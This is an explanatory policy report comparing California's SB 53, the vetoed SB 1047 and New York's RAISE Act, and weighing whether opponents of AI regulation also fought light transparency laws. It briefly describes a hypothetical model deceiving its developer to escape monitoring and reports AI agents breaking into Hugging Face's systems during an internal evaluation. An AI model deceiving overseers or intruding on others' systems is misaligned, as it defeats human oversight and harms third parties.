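# Did opponents of AI regulation also resist light transparency laws? The record on California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act

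## The two laws and the question they raise

California and New York were the first American states to require developers of the most powerful AI models to publish their safety plans and report certain serious incidents to the government. Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) on September 29, 2025. Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act (RAISE Act) that December, and it reached its final form in March 2026. Both are transparency laws. They do not set technical standards for models or require the state to approve them before release.

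Both laws came after SB 1047, a much heavier bill that the California legislature passed in 2024 and that would have put safety duties and liability on AI developers. Technology companies and investors fought it, as did accelerationists, who hold that developers should build AI faster and that rules on building it do more harm than good. Newsom vetoed the bill, and the laws of 2025 dropped most of what its opponents had complained about. How the same opponents treated the lighter laws is therefore evidence of whether they had objected to regulation itself, its cost, states writing the rules, or a threat to their own business.

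### SB 1047 and the veto

Senator Scott Wiener, a San Francisco Democrat, wrote SB 1047, and both houses passed it in late August 2024. The final text, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), imposed duties that began before training. A developer planning a model that would take more than 10^26 computing operations and over $100 million of computing power had to secure it against theft and misuse, write a safety protocol, and build in a way to shut it down completely. Before release, the developer had to test whether the model could cause a "critical harm", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon or $500 million of damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure. The developer could not release the model if an unreasonable risk of such harm remained. From 2026 an independent auditor would check compliance every year, and a senior officer would sign a statement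 about the developer's compliance. A new state body, the Board of Frontier Models, would approve the regulations that set thresholds and audit rules.

The bill enforced these duties through liability. It required "reasonable care", and a court would decide afterwards whether a developer had taken it, based on the quality of the safety protocol, how faithfully the company had followed it, and how it compared with those of similar developers. If a violation caused death, injury or property damage, or posed an imminent threat to public safety, the Attorney General could seek a penalty of up to 10 percent of the cost of the computing power used in training, and up to 30 percent for a later violation. The maximum would be about $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for a later one for a model just over the $100 million threshold, or $100 million and $300 million for a billion-dollar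 model. Developers could also owe damages, including punitive damages.

Silicon Valley's resistance made the headline of the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024). Google, Meta and OpenAI wrote against the bill, as did the startup accelerator Y Combinator and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. Their common complaints were that it made developers responsible for what other people did with a model, that it would discourage companies from releasing models openly, and that national security was a federal matter. Anthropic, another large developer, asked for changes, got some of them, and then told Newsom that the benefits probably outweighed the costs. *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) noted that eight of California's members of Congress also intervened, an unusual step in a state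 matter.

Newsom's position differed from the opponents'. His main objection in *SB 1047 Veto Message* (Newsom, 2024) was that the bill selected models by size and cost. Small, specialized models might prove just as dangerous, so the bill could give the public "a false sense of security", while large models would face stringent standards even for basic tasks. He wanted a framework based more firmly on evidence of what AI systems can do. But he agreed with Wiener that the state could not wait for a catastrophe, and he rejected the argument that AI regulation was not a matter for California. "A California-only approach may well be warranted," he wrote, especially if Congress did not act.

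### From the working group to SB 53

After the veto, Newsom convened the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models. Its leaders were Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist who had argued publicly against SB 1047; Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of the California Supreme Court; and Jennifer Tour Chayes, dean of computing at the University of California, Berkeley. The group released its final report on June 17, 2025. On July 9, Senator Scott Wiener's office announced in *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure* that he had rewritten SB 53 around the group's recommendations. Until then, SB 53 had been a modest bill on whistleblowers and public computing power. The report offered the principle "trust, but verify" but did not endorse any bill, as Wiener's office acknowledged.

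*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) explains the reasoning behind SB 53. Lawmakers who act before they have good evidence may lock in rules that do not work, and those who wait for it may leave the public exposed. SB 53 is meant to ease this dilemma by producing evidence. Companies hold most of the technical knowledge, so they design their own risk management and disclose the grounds for it, and public bodies get some power to check their claims. Cuéllar is a co-author, so this is partly the designers' own account. The statute relies more on trusting companies than on verifying their claims. It gives the state incident reports and confidential risk summaries and protects whistleblowers, but it does not provide for audits of the companies.

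A staff analysis from the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), called the bill "very light-touch" and much narrower than SB 1047. By then, amendments had removed provisions including a future audit requirement. Newsom signed the bill exactly a year after he vetoed SB 1047. The Office of the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California’s world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (2025) presented it as a response to the working group.

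SB 53 also selects developers by size, which fits poorly with the veto message. It keeps the threshold of 10^26 operations and adds a second, annual revenue above $500 million, so it is even less likely than SB 1047 to cover small, specialized models. The big change was in what the state could do to a company above the thresholds, which suggests that how heavy the duties were mattered to Newsom at least as much as which developers they applied to.

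### The four texts compared

New York's law has two versions, and any comparison needs to cover both. The legislature passed the first, the *Responsible AI safety and education act* (New York State Senate, 2025), in June 2025. Hochul signed it on December 19 after negotiating with lawmakers over a "chapter amendment", a second bill that rewrites one the governor has just signed. She signed that amendment on March 27, 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The amendment repeals the earlier article and replaces it with a new one (New York State Senate, 2026).

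| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 as signed | RAISE Act as passed in June 2025 | RAISE Act as now in law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Developers of models above 10^26 operations and $100 million in training compute, or who spend over $10 million fine-tuning such a model; operators of large computing clusters | Frontier developers (above 10^26 operations), with the fullest duties on large ones (revenue above $500 million) | Developers who have trained a frontier model and spent over $100 million in total on compute for such training | Same thresholds as SB 53, for models developed, deployed or operating in New York |
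| What they must publish | Safety protocol and auditor's report, both with redactions | Safety framework (large developers); transparency report for each new model | Safety protocol, with redactions | Safety framework (large developers); transparency report for each new model |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 72 hours | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 72 hours | 72 hours; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
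| Bar on release | Yes, if there is an unreasonable risk of critical harm | None | Yes, if there is an unreasonable risk of critical harm | None based on risk, but large developers must have a current disclosure statement on file and pay a share of the regulator's costs |
| Audits | Yearly and independent, from 2026 | None | None | None |
| Maximum penalty | 10% of training compute cost, then 30%; damages also available | $1 million per violation | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million, then $3 million; also $1,000 a day for failing to file the disclosure statement |
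| Start date | None, because of the veto; audits and the main penalties were to begin January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2026 | 90th day after becoming law | January 1, 2027 |

SB 53's start date comes from the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025), because the act does not state it. New York's start date is in both the amendment and the codified statute, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (2026). The New York law has therefore yet to take effect, although large developers can already register. The state's Attorney General announced a unit to enforce it on November 17, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026).

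The June 2025 version of the RAISE Act was stricter than a light transparency law. It had no audit or shutdown requirement, but it barred risky releases, as SB 1047 did, and its penalties were ten times those of the version now in law. Because it was closer to SB 1047 than to SB 53, lobbying against it in the summer of 2025 is weaker evidence that a company disliked disclosure than lobbying against SB 53 would be. Most of the final version follows SB 53 almost word for word. The notable additions are the shorter deadline, the registration duty, and an office inside the Department of Financial Services with the power to write further rules.

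The reporting deadlines also look more alike than they are, because different events trigger them. SB 1047 and the first RAISE Act required a developer to report the theft of a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves), or a model acting without a user's request, if the event showed a greater risk of critical harm. SB 53 and the final RAISE Act cover only critical safety incidents, a narrower category in which, with one exception, someone must already have been harmed.

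A $1 million fine is less than 0.2 percent of a year's revenue for any company that counts as large. Smaller frontier developers must publish a basic transparency report and report incidents, but neither law's civil penalty for breaking those duties applies to them.

### An example: one release and one incident

A hypothetical developer has $2 billion in annual revenue and is about to release a model above the 10^26 line in California. Under the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), it must already have a safety framework on its website. The framework describes how the company handles ten matters, including the thresholds at which it considers a model's capabilities dangerous, the protections it then applies, its use of outside assessors, the security of its unreleased models, and the risks of using a model inside the company. The company must review the framework every year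 and, within 30 days of any material change, publish the new text and its reasons for the change.

A developer must publish a transparency report on or before the day it releases a model. Much of the report is routine information, namely the developer's website and a way to contact it, the release date, the model's languages and types of output, its intended uses and any restrictions. A large developer must also summarize its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results, and how far outside evaluators took part. A catastrophic risk is a risk of contributing to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. A developer that puts this information in a system card, the technical document that many developers issue with a new model, has complied. Developers may redact trade secrets and security details if they explain in general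 terms what they have removed.

No state official has to approve any of this. SB 53 contains no general ban on releasing a model after the developer's tests find a serious risk. But a large developer must comply with its own framework, so if it promised there to hold back a model with those test results, the release is a violation and the Attorney General can sue. A developer can reduce its legal risk by promising less, as long as its framework still addresses all ten matters.

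Suppose that on June 1, a few weeks after release, staff discover that the model has been deceiving the company to escape monitoring. The deception happened outside any test meant to provoke it and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. This is the only kind of critical safety incident that doesn't require actual harm to people or property. The company has until June 16, 15 days after discovery, to report it to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services. On the reporting form, the company gives the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a short plain description, and whether it involved internal use. If the company finds an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, it must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police or a public safety agency, within 24 hours. The report is exempt from public records requests, and from 2027 the public will see only an annual summary without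 names.

One incident shows how high the reporting threshold is. On July 16, 2026, Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, disclosed that an autonomous AI agent had broken into its systems. Five days later, according to *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena 2026), OpenAI revealed that agents built on two of its own models had done it during an internal evaluation. Some 700 agents took part, according to Mission Local, the San Francisco news site that published Pho's article. At a legislative hearing on August 10, Jonathan Snow, a deputy director of the Office of Emergency Services, said the attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report. That fits the definitions, because unless the deception clause applies, a cyberattack must be reported only if it injures people or causes losses on a catastrophic scale.

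In September 2026 Newsom responded with an executive order that revived parts of SB 1047, according to CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026). Moses's *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* (2026) says the order asked state agencies for recommendations on mandatory independent checks, shutdown mechanisms and wider incident reporting. Because these are only recommendations, developers' binding duties are still those in the example above.

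### Four groups of opponents

The opponents of SB 1047 fall into four main groups with different interests and, in some cases, different records on the later laws, so "industry" is too coarse a word for them.

Accelerationists, and the investors who share their view, have the most explicit philosophy. *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023), by Andreessen Horowitz co-founder Marc Andreessen, argues that technology and markets are the source of nearly all human progress and that slowing AI down will cause deaths that AI could have prevented. Andreessen counts the precautionary principle and talk of existential risk among the ideas he regards as enemies. Guillaume Verdon, a physicist who founded a computing company, reaches similar politics from thermodynamics. He wrote *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets* (2022) under the name Beff Jezos, with another pseudonymous author; "e/acc" is short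 for effective accelerationism. He argues that civilization is part of a physical process that favors systems able to capture more energy and use it more intelligently, and that people should help the process along instead of trying to control it. Andreessen's firm also invests in AI companies and presents itself as a defender of "Little Tech", its name for startups and small developers, so its convictions are hard to separate from its financial interest.

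The trade associations represent many companies, most of which will never train a frontier model. When the Assembly committee's staff listed positions on SB 53 in September 2025, the Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress opposed it outright. The California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and the Computer & Communications Industry Association were listed as "oppose unless amended", a formal position that commits a group to drop its opposition if lawmakers make the changes it names. The staff warned that some groups might not have updated their positions to reflect the latest amendments. An association's members may also disagree with one another about a bill.

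The large AI developers, which would have to comply, have taken different positions. Anthropic supported SB 53. OpenAI fought it but by August 2026 was asking for a stricter version, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*.

Free-market policy analysts at think tanks such as the American Enterprise Institute (AEI) bear none of the compliance costs, so their arguments are somewhat better evidence of principle, although think tanks have donors too. Not all of these analysts oppose disclosure rules. In AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), the institute's John Bailey calls mandated transparency "the right starting point" for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. Dean Ball, an analyst who had criticized SB 1047, sat on the advisory group for *Trust but Verify*, a report on how to carry out SB 53. He has since joined OpenAI.

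Some of SB 1047's critics, including the eight members of Congress and several academic researchers, belong to none of these four groups. But the groups did most of the organized lobbying, and considering them separately keeps one company's support for SB 53 from obscuring an investor's campaign against it.

### A simple test and its weakness

The history above is a rough natural experiment. Between 2024 and 2026, lawmakers followed a heavy bill with several lighter ones on the same subject, aimed at many of the same companies. Opposition should fall with the burden if the objection was cost, but not if it was principle. An association that fought SB 1047 and then went quiet once the audits and large penalties were gone has behaved as if it was worried about cost, unlike an investor who campaigned just as hard against a published safety plan and a 15-day report.

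A company could find the present rules easy to meet and still resist them because it expects more burdensome ones to follow, which makes its opposition harder to interpret. In SB 53, the legislature found that "additional legislation may be needed" if smaller companies' models become dangerous, and New York's new office can consider extra reporting requirements. Newsom's order of September 2026, less than a year after he signed SB 53, shows that this expectation is plausible.

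The test's more serious weakness is that an opponent may object to who makes the rule. A company that would accept SB 53's exact requirements from Congress, but does not want to answer to 50 state legislatures, would oppose the light state law as firmly as the heavy one. The test would wrongly count it as an opponent of regulation in general. SB 53 partly addresses this concern. The Office of Emergency Services may let developers follow an equivalent federal reporting rule instead of the state's, and the act does not apply where federal law overrides it. That may not satisfy a company that objects to state regulation itself, and comparing state laws with each other cannot distinguish such a company from one that opposes all regulation. Better evidence is how the company responds when Congress proposes similar duties, and whether it asks Congress to override state laws without putting any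 duties in their place.

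## The case for opposing even light rules on principle

Someone who objects to AI regulation on principle would oppose a transparency law even if compliance cost almost nothing. Opponents of state AI laws have four main arguments that could apply even to a light law. They say that governments should punish harmful uses of AI rather than regulate its development, no single state may regulate a national market, requiring a company to describe the dangers of its own product violates free speech, and a light rule can lead to heavier ones and to fifty different sets of state rules.

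The arguments about development and speech would also count against a federal law, while the argument about national markets applies only to state laws. The last argument partly applies to a federal law, because Congress could replace the fifty regimes with one but might also write the heavier rules.

### Punishing harmful uses and leaving development alone

Andreessen Horowitz has built its AI policy on this distinction. In *The Little Tech Agenda for AI*, a podcast with the firm's heads of AI policy and government affairs, Perault and McCune (2025) argue that rules should "regulate harmful use, not model development". State fraud laws, for example, already apply to a person who uses AI to commit fraud. In *New York Senate Bill S6953B Veto Request*, a letter against the RAISE Act from the trade association NetChoice, Hedger (2025) compares AI developers to carmakers, whom nobody holds liable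 when a driver speeds. He adds that a developer cannot foresee every misuse of a general-purpose model because its applications are almost unlimited.

Rules on development may also fail to make anyone safer. Perault and Ramaswamy (2025), in *The Commerce Clause in the Age of AI*, point out that a malicious developer could complete all the required procedures and still offer a harmful product. Assessing catastrophic risk could draw a small company's staff away from routine safety problems that affect more people. A developer that has to assess risks but not benefits may hold back something useful. Technical rules also become outdated quickly. A 1998 child safety law specifies fax as a valid way to give consent, and within months of introducing the RAISE Act, New York lawmakers amended it to deal with distillation, the practice of using one model to train another. Laws against the people who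 do harm last longer, they argue, because they do not depend on how the technology works.

Applied to SB 53, this argument becomes a complaint about paperwork. A policy analyst writing for the Chamber of Progress objected that the bill "penalizes the absence of paperwork, not tangible harm", according to *How California's AI safety proposal could pose more risks* (Albergotti, 2025). A company can indeed break SB 53 without hurting anybody. But the comparison with speeding drivers does not fit, because SB 53 penalizes the developer's own failures rather than a user's crimes. Hedger made that comparison about the stricter June 2025 version of the RAISE Act. A closer one for SB 53 would be a duty on carmakers to publish crash-test results and report serious defects.

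The best reply to the argument is that some dangers arise without a malicious user to punish. The Hugging Face break-in, for example, came from an internal OpenAI evaluation. But that case supports rules on development in general better than it supports SB 53, which did not require OpenAI to report it. And if someone uses a model to kill thousands of people, punishment comes too late for the victims.

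Alex Bores, the Assembly member who sponsored the RAISE Act, answered opponents with an economic argument in Transformer's *An intense battle over the RAISE Act is entering its final stretch*. He said companies have strong incentives to take shortcuts on their own safety plans and had not lived up to the spirit of the commitments they made to the White House in 2023. He wanted the government to set "a basic floor of safety" that every company knows it must meet.

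Perault and Ramaswamy are right to ask for evidence that procedures improve safety. Climate reporting offers some evidence that disclosure changes what companies do. In November 2026 a federal appeals court credited studies in which emissions fell by about 7 to 8 percent under mandatory reporting, according to WilmerHale's *Ninth Circuit Allows SB 253 Scope 1 and 2 Reporting to Proceed* (2026). But nobody has a measure of catastrophic risk from AI comparable to the ones companies use for emissions.

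### States and the national market

The main argument of Perault and Ramaswamy's essay is constitutional. The Constitution lets Congress regulate commerce between the states. Courts have inferred from this power an unwritten limit on the states, called the dormant Commerce Clause, which applies even where Congress has passed no law. A state may not discriminate against businesses from other states, burden interstate commerce far more than the local benefits justify, or regulate conduct wholly outside its borders. Few AI bills discriminate openly against out-of-state businesses, so Perault and Ramaswamy rely on the other two limits.

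Courts judge the burden with a test from *Pike v. Bruce Church* (1970). A judge weighs a law's burden on interstate commerce against its local benefits, and strikes the law down if the burden is "clearly excessive." A state law can therefore survive even if its burden is somewhat larger than its benefits. Courts have used the test against laws that required particular safety features on trucks or trains crossing a state.

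The Supreme Court made these challenges harder to win in *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), which upheld a California ban on selling pork from pigs kept in cruel confinement. The majority stressed that farmers could choose to change all their operations, separate out the part that supplied California, or stop selling there. Compliance costs alone were not enough to make the law invalid, at least where producers could pass some of them on to consumers. The Court also declined to treat a law as almost automatically invalid just because it has practical effects in other states. The *Pike* test survived because six justices wanted to keep it. Four of those six, led by Chief Justice John Roberts and one vote short of a majority, sided with the pork producers, citing costs of $290 million to $348 million among other harms.

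Perault and Ramaswamy's answer to *Ross* is that an AI developer lacks the pork farmer's choices:

- **Leaving the state.** Users can easily get around a ban on using a model in New York, and a developer that releases a model openly cannot control where other companies deploy it.
- **Separating operations.** A safety protocol describes a whole model, so a statement about the risks in one state would probably violate the law.
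- **Passing on the cost.** The leading companies all offer free versions, which have no price to raise.

The authors concede that a judge might see free access as just a company's preferred way of doing business, and the court in *Ross* refused to count that kind of loss. They add that the RAISE Act would make a company in Seattle or Austin publish information about decisions its staff made there, and that its threshold counted spending on training anywhere. They cite as precedent a 2025 decision in which a federal appeals court struck down a Minnesota law because it controlled the price of insulin in sales outside the state.

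Their account of the benefits is less convincing. They write that neither New York's bill nor the California bill they examine has "a single provision that strengthens protections against unsafe or harmful use", only costly procedures. Yet they also warn that the RAISE Act could stop a developer from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and such a ban is more than a procedure, even if it may be bad policy.

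The essay came out on September 2, 2025, while SB 53 was still before the legislature, but does not mention that bill. The California bill it examines at length is AB 1018, which concerns discrimination by AI systems. AB 1018 proposed evaluations of whether a system was likely to affect some groups worse than others, outside audits, detailed disclosures to customers, and a designated employee to oversee compliance. According to a legislative committee's summary, the bill could cost local government agencies alone hundreds of millions of dollars a year. The United States Studies Centre's *Landmark laws for AI transparency* lists the firm's constitutional argument among the industry's reactions to SB 53, which makes the essay seem more directly relevant than it is.

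Parts of the reasoning apply to SB 53, since it counts computing operations wherever the training happens and a developer cannot sensibly write a safety framework for California alone. Still, the challenge looks much weaker against SB 53 than against the bills in the essay. SB 53 lacks AB 1018's audits and the RAISE Act's bar on release, which according to the essay is a bigger threat to small companies than compliance costs. Its most extensive duties apply only to large developers. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta all have their headquarters in California, and much of the conduct they must disclose therefore happens there. Publishing a document for the whole country also costs about as much as publishing it for Californians alone. After *Ross*, a court would probably not find that burden clearly excessive, even if it doubted the benefits.

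### Compelled speech

The First Amendment limits the government's power to make people speak as well as its power to silence them. In his letter for NetChoice, Hedger argued that the RAISE Act compels speech by making companies describe how they "reduce the risk of critical harm". He relied on *NetChoice v. Bonta* (2024), in which the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, blocked a state law requiring online services to report on the risks their products posed to children. The court objected that the law required businesses to give opinions about those risks.

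*First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws* (Sokhansanj and Arnold, 2026) explains that the outcome of a First Amendment challenge depends heavily on which of three tests the court applies. Strict scrutiny is the default when the government dictates what someone must say. The state has to show that the law is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest, and few laws survive. For commercial speech, courts can use the intermediate *Central Hudson* test, which requires a law to directly advance a substantial interest and go no further than necessary. The most lenient test, from *Zauderer*, lets the government require disclosure of "purely factual and uncontroversial" information that reasonably relates to a substantial interest, unless the requirement is unjustified or unduly burdensome.

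Courts used to apply *Zauderer* to most factual disclosures by businesses, but they have become less willing to do so since 2018, when the Supreme Court struck down a California law on notices in crisis pregnancy centers. The working group behind SB 53 advised in its final report, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), that courts are more likely to uphold a duty to disclose facts than a duty to disclose "highly subjective" information.

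A ruling of November 9, 2026 shows where the Ninth Circuit now draws that line. The US Chamber of Commerce and other business groups had challenged two California climate disclosure laws. The judges let the state require large companies to report their own emissions and those from the energy they buy. According to WilmerHale, the majority saw these as facts about a company's own operations that bear on investment, and applied the intermediate test.

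The judges applied strict scrutiny to two other requirements, that companies report emissions from elsewhere in their supply chains and that they report climate-related financial risks, and found both likely unconstitutional. Their reasoning on the risk reports is the most relevant to AI. According to Morrison Foerster's *Ninth Circuit Leaves Core California Emissions Disclosures in Place* (2026), they objected that companies would have to make predictions about an uncertain future and value judgments on a politically contested subject, within a framework set by the state. The panel was divided and decided only which claims were likely to succeed.

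SB 53 requires both kinds of information. A model's release date, its languages and the extent of outside evaluation are facts. The disclosures that matter most for safety, a summary of the company's catastrophic risk assessments and a statement of the point at which a capability becomes dangerous, are closer to the predictions that troubled the court.

California could answer that the required disclosures concern the company's own product, and that the company chooses its own thresholds and wording. In a 2024 case about social media, the Ninth Circuit suggested that a state may require companies to disclose their existing content moderation policies. A safety framework is similar, but SB 53 also dictates ten matters it must address. The speech objection therefore has force against part of SB 53, and probably more now than when Hedger wrote. It is harder to assess in New York, because Ninth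 Circuit rulings do not bind courts there.

A pending case about AI may clarify the law. Elon Musk's xAI is challenging AB 2013, a California law that requires developers to publish summaries of their training data. In March 2026 a district judge refused to block the law. He applied the intermediate test but warned that xAI had "a distinct possibility of prevailing on the merits" as the case developed, Sokhansanj and Arnold report. The Ninth Circuit heard the appeal on November 18 and had not published a decision by November 28, according to *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026). If courts reject duties to disclose facts about training data, SB 53's risk assessments will be much more vulnerable to legal challenge. Even if California wins, the status of those assessments will remain uncertain, because they call for more judgment than summaries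 of training data do.

NetChoice has not raised the free-speech objection against every frontier AI bill. On September 29, 2025, it asked Newsom to veto five technology bills, mostly on free-speech grounds (Lilly, 2025, *One Big Beautiful Veto Request*). It described two AI bills on the list as more of the same after SB 1047, but the list did not include SB 53. Newsom signed SB 53 the same day, so NetChoice may have expected a veto request to fail. In June 2026, NetChoice opposed an Illinois bill on frontier developers, attacking its audit requirement but making no free-speech argument (Bos, 2026, *Illinois SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act Veto Request*).

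### Heavier rules and fifty regimes

The fourth argument is that even a light law will lead to heavier burdens. In September 2025, AI companies opposed SB 53 as the first step down a slippery slope, Albergotti reported. OpenAI warned lawmakers that they might be creating the "CEQA of AI innovation". CEQA, the California Environmental Quality Act of 1970, began as a seemingly simple requirement that development not harm the environment. In Albergotti's account, it left the state hardly able to do anything without long legal battles.

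The comparison with CEQA is a useful warning about how a procedural law can grow, but CEQA became so burdensome largely because private parties could sue to stop a project. Only the Attorney General can seek civil penalties under SB 53, so the legislature would have to change who can enforce the law for it to grow in the same way.

Legislatures and governors could still add to the rules directly, and some evidence suggests they will. The Illinois bill would require large developers to hire independent auditors every year from 2028, with penalties of up to $3 million. Bos wrote that this went "materially further" than California and New York. Newsom's order of September 2026 may also lead to the return of parts of SB 1047.

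Lawmakers have also made AI rules lighter, as California did after SB 1047 and New York did when it rewrote the RAISE Act. Colorado lawmakers delayed an AI law that Governor Jared Polis had criticized even though he signed it. The record since 2024 therefore does not show that rules only get heavier. The argument that light rules lead to heavier ones also depends on believing that the later rules would be bad. Because SB 53 is meant to produce evidence, its supporters would count a stricter law based on that evidence as a success.

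Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, and Kevin Frazier of the University of Texas School of Law make the fullest case against fifty different state regimes. Thierer (2025), in *Adam Thierer Testimony, Hearing on "AI at a Crossroads"*, told a House subcommittee that more than 1,000 AI bills were pending across the country, including almost 50 in California and over 130 in New York. He warned that even basic terms such as "high risk" would have dozens of definitions. He quoted Hochul's remark a week earlier that different rules in different states were not "a model for inspiring innovation".

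In *Blue States Plot to Defeat Trump's AI Policy Vision*, Frazier and Thierer focus more on the power of a few large states. They accuse lawmakers in California, Colorado, Illinois and New York of trying to impose their will on the rest of the country. Their examples are rules on pricing, employment, chatbots and discrimination, and they name neither SB 53 nor the RAISE Act.

Thierer makes two separate complaints about state rules in his testimony. If the rules conflict, companies face confusion and repeated costs. If companies all follow the strictest large state instead, they have a single rule to meet, but people in other states have no vote on it.

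The two laws have so far conflicted little for frontier developers, because New York's final text largely copies SB 53. In *Governing Frontier AI*, Tran (2025) suggests that SB 53 could be a blueprint for a national framework. The complaint about large states is harder to answer, because a developer that operates in both states will have to meet New York's 72-hour deadline for most incident reports, regardless of California's deadline.

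The sponsors of the RAISE Act mostly answer that Congress has left them no alternative. Bores told Transformer that the best version of the law would be federal, but "the optimal version is one that exists". His co-sponsor, State Senator Andrew Gounardes, said that Congress could not "legislate its way out of a paper bag". That is a good reason for a state to act before Congress does, but it does not explain why the state's law should remain once Congress has passed a comparable one.

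### Which objections would also apply to Congress

In his testimony, Thierer wanted Congress to override state rules on frontier models and give oversight of their safety to federal standards bodies. But he also said Congress could consider "light-touch" federal rules, which might include "new transparency requirements or tailored liability rules". His argument against a law like SB 53 is therefore mainly an argument against state regulation, and someone who holds it can support the same disclosures at the federal level.

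Perault and Ramaswamy are harder to classify. Their constitutional argument applies only to states, and they say Congress should govern the national AI market. But they also doubt that safety protocols and compelled disclosures make anyone safer, and that doubt would apply to a federal law too. The free-speech objection also applies to Congress, as does the fear of heavier rules, since a federal disclosure law could be expanded later.

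Few opponents say outright that no government should act yet. Steven Sinofsky, a former Microsoft executive, comes closest in an Andreessen Horowitz podcast, *Steven Sinofsky* (Sinofsky, Jaffee and Puccini, 2026). He argues that governments are rushing to regulate AI before they understand it and that existing laws may already cover many of the risks. That argument would apply equally to federal, California and New York rules, but it is about timing and could weaken as governments learn more.

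### What accelerationists have said about the two laws

The best-known accelerationists have said very little about either law. Guillaume Verdon, the founder of effective accelerationism, was one of 228 people who signed *Open Letter*, an appeal to veto SB 1047, but he does not appear to have made any public statement on SB 53 or the RAISE Act. Marc Andreessen does not appear to have made one either. He discussed AI and California at length on Joe Rogan's podcast in May 2026, but his firm's summary of the conversation, *Marc Andreessen on AI, California, and the Future of America* (Andreessen and Rogan, 2026), mentions neither law.

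Their silence is hard to interpret. They may have thought the lighter laws unimportant, or Andreessen may have left the subject to his firm. Its policy staff criticized the RAISE Act, and it backed a group that campaigned against the act. The detailed arguments against state laws come from lobbyists, lawyers and think-tank analysts, most of whom say they would accept some federal role.

Accelerationists oppose rules because rules slow AI down, so their philosophy doesn't settle whether to oppose light transparency laws either. An accelerationist who concluded that publishing a safety framework delayed nothing would have little reason to fight SB 53, except fear that another law would follow.

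## The case that the dispute was about cost and drafting

A company may oppose a bill because it thinks the bill costs too much or is badly drafted, even if it has no theory of regulation. On this view, the opponents of SB 1047 objected to particular burdens, and their opposition softened as lawmakers removed those burdens.

The best argument for this view is that SB 1047 and SB 53 impose different kinds of cost. A company could oppose SB 1047's open-ended liability and accept SB 53's small, predictable expense without changing its views.

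Lawmakers responded as if the complaints were about particular burdens. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) observed that state bills moved from liability toward transparency partly because of the controversy over SB 1047. In July 2025 Wiener wrote to Google, Meta and OpenAI asking for input on SB 53, and most technology executives did not publicly oppose the bill, according to Project Liberty's *From veto to victory* (2025). Companies continued to lobby privately. Transformer's *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance* reported that they complained about needless paperwork, trade secrets and a patchwork of state laws, but mostly in Wiener's office rather than in opinion articles.

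### What the business associations wanted changed

The most detailed list of objections to SB 53 is in a joint letter from the California Chamber of Commerce, the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA) and TechNet, which the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection quoted at length in September 2025. A year earlier, CCIA (2024) had published a business coalition's letter opposing SB 1047 outright. The three associations took an "oppose unless amended" position on SB 53. They thanked Wiener for recent improvements and asked for further changes.

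The associations wanted the law to cover risky models whatever the size of the company that built them. They argued that small companies can build powerful and dangerous models, citing the Chinese developer DeepSeek, and they had made the same point about SB 1047. The working group's report supports them in cautioning against thresholds based on the size of the developer. But the associations overstated the gap in coverage when they wrote that SB 53 applied only to companies with at least $500 million in revenue. Smaller frontier developers have some duties under the law too.

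The associations also asked lawmakers to state that a developer's duties do not extend to models that unaffiliated companies have substantially modified. Other companies routinely adapt models, sometimes in ways that increase the risk. The bill already excluded harm that a model caused in combination with other software, if the model did not materially contribute to it, but the associations wanted a more explicit limit. This was a reasonable drafting request, and the public would have lost little if lawmakers had granted it.

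The associations went further on trade secrets. They wanted a rule that never required developers to disclose sensitive information, instead of one that made developers justify their redactions. They also objected to the confidential summaries that large developers must send to the Office of Emergency Services, which cover the risks of using their models internally. They argued that every three months was too often and that criminals or foreign adversaries might get hold of the summaries.

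The worry about theft is reasonable, since one state office would hold sensitive information about several companies. The complaint about frequency is weaker, because a developer may set another reasonable schedule. The associations also claimed the working group's support, but in the passage they quoted, the group urged care with specific details of vulnerabilities. It accepted that companies can safely publish general details about risks, and SB 53 requires only a summary.

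The associations saw no need for special whistleblower rules for one industry, because California already protects employees who report illegal conduct or unsafe working conditions. They also found the bill's standard, a "specific and substantial danger" to the public, too subjective. The working group had pointed out that a company can do something dangerous, such as releasing a model in breach of its own safety policy, without breaking any law. SB 53 closes part of that gap by making a large developer's framework binding, so the general whistleblower law should protect an employee who reports a breach of it. The associations were right that the special rules partly overlap with existing law, but they also protect employees who report a catastrophic danger that breaks no rule, and add an anonymous reporting channel inside large companies.

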